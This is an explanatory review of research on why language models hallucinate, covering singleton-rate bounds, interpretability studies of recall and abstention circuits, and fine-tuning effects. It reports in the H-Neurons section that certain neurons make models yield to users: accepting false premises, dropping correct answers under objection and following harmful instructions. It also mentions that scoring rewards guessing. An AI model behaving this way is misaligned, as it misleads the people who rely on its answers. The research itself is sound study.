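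This proof doesn't depend on neural networks or on generating text one token at a time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore reject the idea that hallucination comes from a model starting a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, though they accept that a particular architecture can add errors.

### Why pre-training makes δ small

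A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement. Vempala (2025) used this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, to show why the theorem needs the δ term. If the source in the birthday example always gives the date, this model has a δ of 1, which makes the bound negative. A model that only recites random training examples also makes no errors, and its δ is roughly the share of the source text that is missing from its training data.

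Both are bad predictors of text, and pre-training moves a model away from them. Suppose developers multiplied the probability of every statement above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. Training that has reached a minimum should therefore have removed the gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

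Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model could report its confidence accurately and abstain whenever it is unsure, and still have a large δ. As evidence that pre-training produces calibrated models, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect support, because choosing among four letters is a much narrower task than generating statements.

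### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn the patterns of spelling well enough to tell valid spellings from invalid ones, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can recognize the right date only if that date was in the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication year of *The Shining*, which no rule determines.

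How often birthdays cause errors therefore depends on how much of the source concerns people the training data doesn't cover. This share is called the missing mass, and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone. Suppose a sample has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere in the other nine is 2/10, because this happens only for the two people who appear once. The share of statements whose subject appears exactly once is thus an estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

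Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr, and leave abstentions out when they count singletons. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects it to the classifier. Since the training data contains nothing about an unseen person's birthday, the proof can treat the true date as though someone drew it at random after training had finished. Whatever labels the classifier gives the possible dates, its expected error rate for that person is then 1/2. Doubling this gives 1 for each unseen person, so 2 × err_iiv comes to about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%, the result for N training examples is:

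err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

The errors counted by this bound concern facts the model never saw in training. The number of singletons, or facts it saw only once, indicates how many unseen facts there are. The bound would therefore hold even if the model memorized every singleton perfectly.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version for models that generate text without a prompt. With n training documents, again with a probability of at least 99%, it is:

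hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

They called the singleton rate the monofact rate, and illustrated the theorem with posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of a calibrated model's posts on the subject will be false. That version of the theorem did not allow for abstentions, and it assumed that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also required calibration at every level of probability, whereas the newer proof uses only one cutoff.

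### A 20% singleton rate at two corpus sizes

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the newer result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This example leaves out the correction terms, which matter a great deal when N is small. N is the number of training statements about birthdays, not tokens. The table includes the correction terms, with δ set to zero.

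| | N = 10,000 | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20% | 20% |
| Minus 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 90.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Guaranteed minimum error rate | none (−70.8%) | 18.0% |
| Error rate that some calibrated model can stay within | 32.9% | 20.1% |

With 10,000 statements the bound is far below zero, and so guarantees nothing, because the allowance for an unlucky sample is larger than the singleton rate. A model trained on the smaller corpus would not necessarily make fewer errors. The bound rises above zero at about 330,000 statements. At 100 million the simple version of the example is nearly right, as long as δ is small. A δ of 0.1 would lower the minimum from 18% to 8%.

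The last row comes from a second part of the theorem, which describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. This model memorizes every birthday in the training data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore isn't enough to stop the errors, because the model learns how often to abstain but still guesses whenever it answers about an unseen person.

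The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million statements are about people who appear once, and the other 80 million are about 800,000 people who appear 100 times each. The singleton rate is 20%, but 96% of the people appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise applies when users ask about people in proportion to how often the training source mentions them. Users will see fewer errors than predicted if they mostly ask about celebrities, and more if they ask about private individuals.

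More training text may not reduce false statements much. Kalai and Vempala point out that when frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the fraction of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the sample grows. Obituaries and town meeting minutes, for example, keep adding names that appear nowhere else.

### How far the assumptions limit the result

Real training text contains errors, users' prompts differ from the training text, and most facts can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues leave out these complications and expect each one to raise the error rate. Since they are proving a minimum error rate, the omissions do little to weaken their argument.

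The assumption of a small δ is more important, because fine-tuning can break it. One section of the preprint is headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been through pre-training. The preprint shows that hallucinations aren't inevitable in general by describing a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. Vempala said that later training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. The Nature paper attributes the failure to reach zero to tests that reward guessing, and proposes stating in the prompt how a test scores errors.

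Making a model less calibrated is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that leads to hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They identified a property they call innovation, the probability that a model outputs a statement that is not in its training data. Calibration together with a large missing mass implies innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not eliminate hallucination once a model innovates.

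This nearly implies that a model must either repeat its training data or make things up, because Das and Srivastava, like Kalai and Vempala, assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but fails for sums and for conclusions that follow from two training pages together, since a model that can reason has grounds to treat some unseen statements as more likely to be true than others.

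### Experiments with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with data whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 movie records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

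A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The bound can still hold if miscalibration accounted for the difference, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They did not treat the bound as an equation, because the size of each effect varied with the model and the data.

They then fine-tuned four transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again meant less hallucination. They also tried deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating some training examples. In the small T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Miao and Kearns think the repeated facts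 drew probability away from uncertain statements, where true and false ones look alike.

The results for GPT-2 were less encouraging. Repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition early in training reduced it by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is more similar to today's chatbots than T5 is, since it also uses only a decoder, whereas T5 has a separate encoder for its input. Repetition could also cause a model to insert the repeated facts where they don't belong.

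Kalai and colleagues say that this study largely corroborates their theory. Its results support the direction of the effect, but all the models are small and several years old, and the transformers learned the biographies in fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much of a large model's hallucination comes from missing facts. The study also isn't fully independent. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match Kalai's and Vempala's.

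### Errors that missing facts do not explain

The singleton bound is a minimum, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of publications. A paper's title usually appears on its authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so few titles should be singletons. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing references.

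Their explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, even one built from the same training data. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model's weights must encode much more than titles. They saw this as a reason to let models consult a database when answering. These explanations are plausible, but they don't follow from the singleton bound, which doesn't explain one of the best-known forms of hallucination.

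Theorem 1 covers errors of this kind, because a model that represents something poorly will classify it poorly. An old example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of…" from the same sentence beginning with "He", since both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must choose the wrong ending at least half the time.

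Modern models have similar weaknesses. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model received the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Spelling the word out probably helped more than extra copies of it in the training data would have.

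Some questions are hard for any computer. For example, a model can't be expected to decrypt a message protected by a strong cipher, however much true text it has trained on. It can still avoid making a false statement by declining to answer.

### Whether every model must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. In their formal world, a function f gives the only correct output for each input, and a model hallucinates if its output differs from f's on at least one input.

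Their proof uses diagonalization, the method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They define f so that f(s₀) differs from the output of h₀ on s₀, f(s₁) differs from the output of h₁ on s₁, and so on, which makes every model wrong about at least one input. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they let f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ.

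The proof is valid, but f is designed to differ from the models' outputs. Xu and colleagues extend the conclusion to chatbots, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. This shows at most that a given model will answer some questions incorrectly. It gives no reason to think that those questions include any about drug doses or court cases, or that anyone will ask them.

Xu and colleagues also allow for exceptions that matter in practice. They accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, although their definition, read literally, would count "I don't know" as wrong whenever f gives another output. They say their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a search engine, but they leave open how well such aids would work at scale.

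*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument but disputes its practical importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no user would notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the algorithm.

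Their result answers Xu and colleagues well, but it gives developers little reassurance. It makes no assumptions about patterns in language, so it doesn't rely on a model generalizing from one prompt to another, and it could require far more data than any real corpus contains. Kalai and colleagues' bound is more informative about current models because it ties the error rate to a quantity that can be measured in a finite corpus. It is also easier to avoid, since the model only has to abstain.

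### Falsehoods learned from human text

This section has so far assumed that the training text is true. If the text contains falsehoods, such as the myth that Edison invented the light bulb, a model can learn it perfectly and still give wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala treat false training text as a separate cause of hallucination and call the resulting answers "imitative falsehoods", a term from TruthfulQA.

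In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes "the objectively best razor a man can get". Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of the company's advertising slogan, when the right response is that there is no objective answer.

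Repetition helps a model learn a myth just as much as a fact such as a birthday. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times in the training data, so its singleton rate is zero and the singleton bound predicts no errors. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure may not help, because the model may give the myth a high probability. The larger models of 2021 did worse, possibly because they were better at reproducing what people write.

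Newer models make fewer errors of this type, mainly because of training done after pre-training. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite work on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, though some other hallucinations remained. Later training can correct famous myths because accurate text about them is easy to find, but feedback on other questions would not give a model an unknown person's birthday.

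TruthfulQA is still in use. Official updates have fixed typos, removed outdated questions and added a version in which the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. *DISCO* used the revised set of 791 questions. *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, used the test's lists of right and wrong answers to judge free-form responses. Because the questions and answers have been public for five years, newer models may well have trained on them, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will avoid repeating misconceptions the test doesn't cover.

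## How a model recalls a fact, and how recall fails inside the network

A model can fail to recall a fact that appeared many times in its training data. To find out why, researchers trace the computation that turns a question into an answer, and change parts of it to see which ones affect the answer. They need the model's weights for this, so most of the work uses openly released models with fewer than 15 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

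### From a name to its attributes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. For a given token, layer ℓ computes:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

The term a(ℓ) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Many attention heads work in parallel, and each has its own weights that determine which tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The term m(ℓ) comes from the feed-forward sublayer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits get higher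 probabilities.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", to which the right continuation is "Apple". They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers add related information to the vector at the last token of the name. For "Iron Man", the tokens that best matched this vector included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".
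2. Information about the relation, here ownership, moves from the other words of the prompt to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads carry the matching attribute from the name to the last position, where it becomes the next token.

When Geva and colleagues blocked the connections from the name to the last position in a few middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the connections from the other words lowered it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Attention heads performed the extraction in about 70% of the predictions. Earlier research had placed stored facts mainly in the MLP sublayers of the middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues emphasize lower ones. The methods also differ, since the earlier research tested where restoring a vector repairs a damaged prediction, while blocking tests where information travels.

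The study used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now very old, and only prompts that they completed correctly. Even so, one example suggests how recall could go wrong. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the best-matching tokens in GPT-2 included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The first step seems to add whatever is associated with a name, so a wrong attribute of the right type can be available to the later steps.

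### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A network can also contain a signal for whether it has anything to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

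x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, and most of the activations a₁, a₂, … are zero. A direction d is a feature if it corresponds to a recognizable property of the text, such as its topic or language.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown items were in the middle layers.

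The team then added a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream, a method called steering. Strengthening the unknown-item feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-item feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Steering toward "unknown" also affected the third step of recall by reducing how much the extracting heads drew on the name, even when the name was known.

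These features came from the pre-trained model but controlled refusals in the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, showed how such a connection can work. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. When asked the same thing as a chat question, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. In chats, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer.

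A model can invent an answer when the name in a question is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. When they strengthened the same features on the Batkin question, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess.

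Some of the changes did not have the expected effect. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The changes that did work were often far stronger than anything in normal use. In Gemma, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments show that these features can change a model's behaviour, but not how many ordinary hallucinations come from this mechanism.

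### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Questions about unfamiliar names are only some of the questions a model should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used questions with no definite answer and questions whose answer was missing from the supplied text. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They counted an answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination because nothing supported it.

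They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token. Let A be the set of tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and let C be all other tokens. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is:

Δ(x) = highest logit in C − highest logit in A

The model leans toward answering if the margin is zero or more, and toward abstaining if it is negative. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81% of the time (an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance). But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable, but often answered them anyway.

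Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLP sublayers. To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate that could turn its output down to zero. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to close all the gates in one run and to open them all in another. They classed components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting commitment, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. The two groups form the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

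The components that promote commitment tend to come earlier. On average, the running total rose toward answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained, and then dropped sharply when the model did abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction exists but is often too late and too weak.

The two labels are not clear-cut. Disabling the commitment components should have made the models abstain more, but it changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining. It also reduced how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions, much more than disabling random components did. The commitment components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question can be answered, as well as pushing toward an answer.

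Amplifying components moderately, to at most three times their normal strength, had the expected effect, but it reduced one error while increasing the other. Nguyen and colleagues got better results with a separate policy, a small network trained to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer. The last figure in the table is calculated from the others, assuming that half of the questions were unanswerable.

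| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Trained policy | 12.7% | about 25% |

The policy made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the sign of the margin did. A similar network trained on random components from outside the circuit averaged about 69%, no better than the margin, which is good evidence that the policy's gain came from using the circuit. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole vectors from inside the model, reached about 79%. On two datasets not used in training, the policy's gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points. Most of the improvement also came from declining fewer answerable questions. If the calculated figure is right, the models would still have answered about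 a quarter of the unanswerable ones. A developer could lower that share by requiring more confidence before the model answers.

Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. In those cases, the model may have stored the right answer, so abstaining is not the only possible remedy.

### Missing facts and failed recall

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked each question six times to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it knows but gets wrong. They treated a fact as missing if the model never answered correctly and as known if it always did, and they set aside the rest. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be entirely factual and precise.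 Such instructions produced errors on 4–12% of known questions, depending on the model and dataset. When the prompt contained three wrong answers to other questions, the rate was 11–24%.

A further instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but no more than about 3% of the errors on facts the model lacked. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) adds a third condition, that the model assigns high certainty to its wrong answer. Errors that meet it are especially hard to catch because checking for missing knowledge or low certainty won't detect them.

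These studies used small models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues devised a test for larger models that needs no access to the weights. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each fact. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could complete the passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, more than half the time. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction is where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

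GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions required several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Even with reasoning, the models could not recall 11–12% of the facts.

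Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. The definitions don't as easily explain why recall is worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For obscure pages, it had stored 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Questions in the reverse direction were also harder to answer, but not when the right answer was listed among several choices.

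These results are consistent with the singleton bound, because the bound concerns facts missing from the training data, and few facts from Wikipedia are missing from it. The share of errors due to failed recall must therefore depend heavily on which questions are asked.

A model can also recall two facts separately but fail to combine them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates and answered separate questions about two facts, one that ruled out the wrong candidate and one that fitted the right one. In one Claude setting, the model answered both separate questions correctly on about 61% of the items where it chose the wrong candidate. At most 5.5% of wrong choices came on items where the model got both questions wrong.

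### When the right answer loses to another token

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside models for correct answers that never reached the output. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about people, books and other entities. For each wrong answer, they checked whether they could pick out the first token of the right answer from the model's middle layers, ahead of other answers of the same type. A trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, did this for 27–31% of the wrong answers. A control probe trained on random labels did it for 10–15%, so a good part of the signal was real. Two other methods had similar or higher success rates, but often succeeded on different questions.

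To appear in the output, the right token also needs the highest logit. Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final vector to the level typical of the model's successful answers. The token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, whereas a random change of the same size almost never did this. But only 31–38% of the full answers were correct, because the model still had to generate the rest of the answer. The method also requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct a model. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair, which weakens the idea that the right answer had narrowly missed having the highest logit.

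The wording of the prompt affected how much support the right token received, and the model answered some questions correctly in one format but not in another. Copying the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a different question did so in at most 12%. A common wrong token also tended to start with an advantage, but removing the part of the vector associated with word frequency rarely recovered the answer.

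Other researchers doubt that a model's internal vectors hold much more knowledge than its answers show. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a popular myth could look much like a correct fact in those states, since the model recalls both. Ruscio and Thompson themselves avoid describing a readable token as something the model knows or believes.

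### Neurons associated with hallucination

Some researchers have looked for the source of hallucination in single neurons, the units of the MLP sublayers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, compared neuron activity during true and false answers to trivia questions in six models. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, with a penalty that forced it to use few neurons, and it kept fewer than one in a thousand. Using only these neurons, the classifier identified false answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, against 56–68% with the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions and, in most of the models, on questions about invented things.

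Amplifying the neurons made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading documents, to abandon correct answers when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Suppressing them generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons promote compliance with the user over accuracy, sometimes leading to false answers. The same neurons predicted errors in the pre-trained versions of the models, so they seem to predate fine-tuning.

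*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the work on two 4-billion-parameter models. Detection worked again, but the selection of neurons was partly arbitrary. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had left out, and retraining on resampled data selected a noticeably different set. Turning the selected neurons off lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while turning off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. These results show no improvement in recall, but the model could still have hallucinated less. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so replacing false answers with "I don't know" would not have raised accuracy.

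Researchers also disagree about whether the neurons are the same across subjects. Gao and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trivia carried over well to biomedicine. Cavus and colleagues found some transfer between all three of their question sets, but no neuron was selected for all three. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested six subject areas in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects, only a little better than guessing. Some pairs of subjects, such as law and science, shared more than others, and a few transfers did worse than chance. A developer who finds such neurons with trivia questions therefore can't assume that turning them down will help with legal questions.

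## How fine-tuning and scoring teach a model to guess or to abstain

Every model lacks some facts and fails to recall others, so people will always ask it questions it can't answer correctly. Whether it guesses or abstains depends largely on fine-tuning, in which developers choose the answers it imitates and how to score the answers it produces. Research on this subject has mostly measured factual errors, by comparing answers with the world.

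### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Supervised fine-tuning data can contain facts the model never learned in pre-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the pre-trained model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the copies had to rely on what they had learned in pre-training.

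The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. The harm came later. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the best stopping point but 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple formula fitted the results well:

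accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the fine-tuning data that was known facts the model had learned to answer, and U is the share that was unknown facts it had learned to answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained without this change answered every question and got 43.0% right.

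Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model fine-tuned on answers it has no basis for learns what such answers look like in general, and falls back on that pattern whenever a question is unfamiliar. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to an even split between B and C.

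In a second test, on trivia, Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know". The model then abstained more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to match the questions that are unfamiliar to the model being trained, so a dataset that teaches one model to abstain may teach another to guess.

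### Later replications and a rival explanation

The effect also appears in newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when the data contained only known facts.

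The mix of facts matters as well as the amount. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used biographies of invented people, some of which they had taught the model beforehand. A few new facts of one type, such as people's universities, did severe damage if the data contained no familiar facts of that type, and much less if it did. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training undid much of the damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested a similar remedy and found that mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented the loss.

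Gekhman and colleagues thought their model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally new to the model, so a general habit should have lowered accuracy on real places equally. But after a million facts, the realistic names had lowered it by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model slightly toward answering "Greece" when asked about Milan.

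This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had, but it is less informative about questions a model never could answer, where Kang and colleagues found imitation. Both effects could occur in the same model, and they call for different remedies. To protect old facts, Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, the same method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

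Another approach is to remove the unknown facts from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the responses in a public instruction dataset into claims and questioned the pre-trained Qwen3 4B about each one. They deleted the 21% of factual claims that it couldn't recall consistently, and turned a response into a refusal if too little was left. After the model was fine-tuned on the edited data, Wikipedia supported 56% of the claims in its biographies, up from 36%. But the number of supported claims fell by half, because the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4.

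Becker and colleagues also ran a version with the same number of refusals in every training set. When the other responses contained only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5% when half the claims in those responses were known and 39.1% when none were, so removing only some of the unknown claims brought almost no benefit in this small test.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

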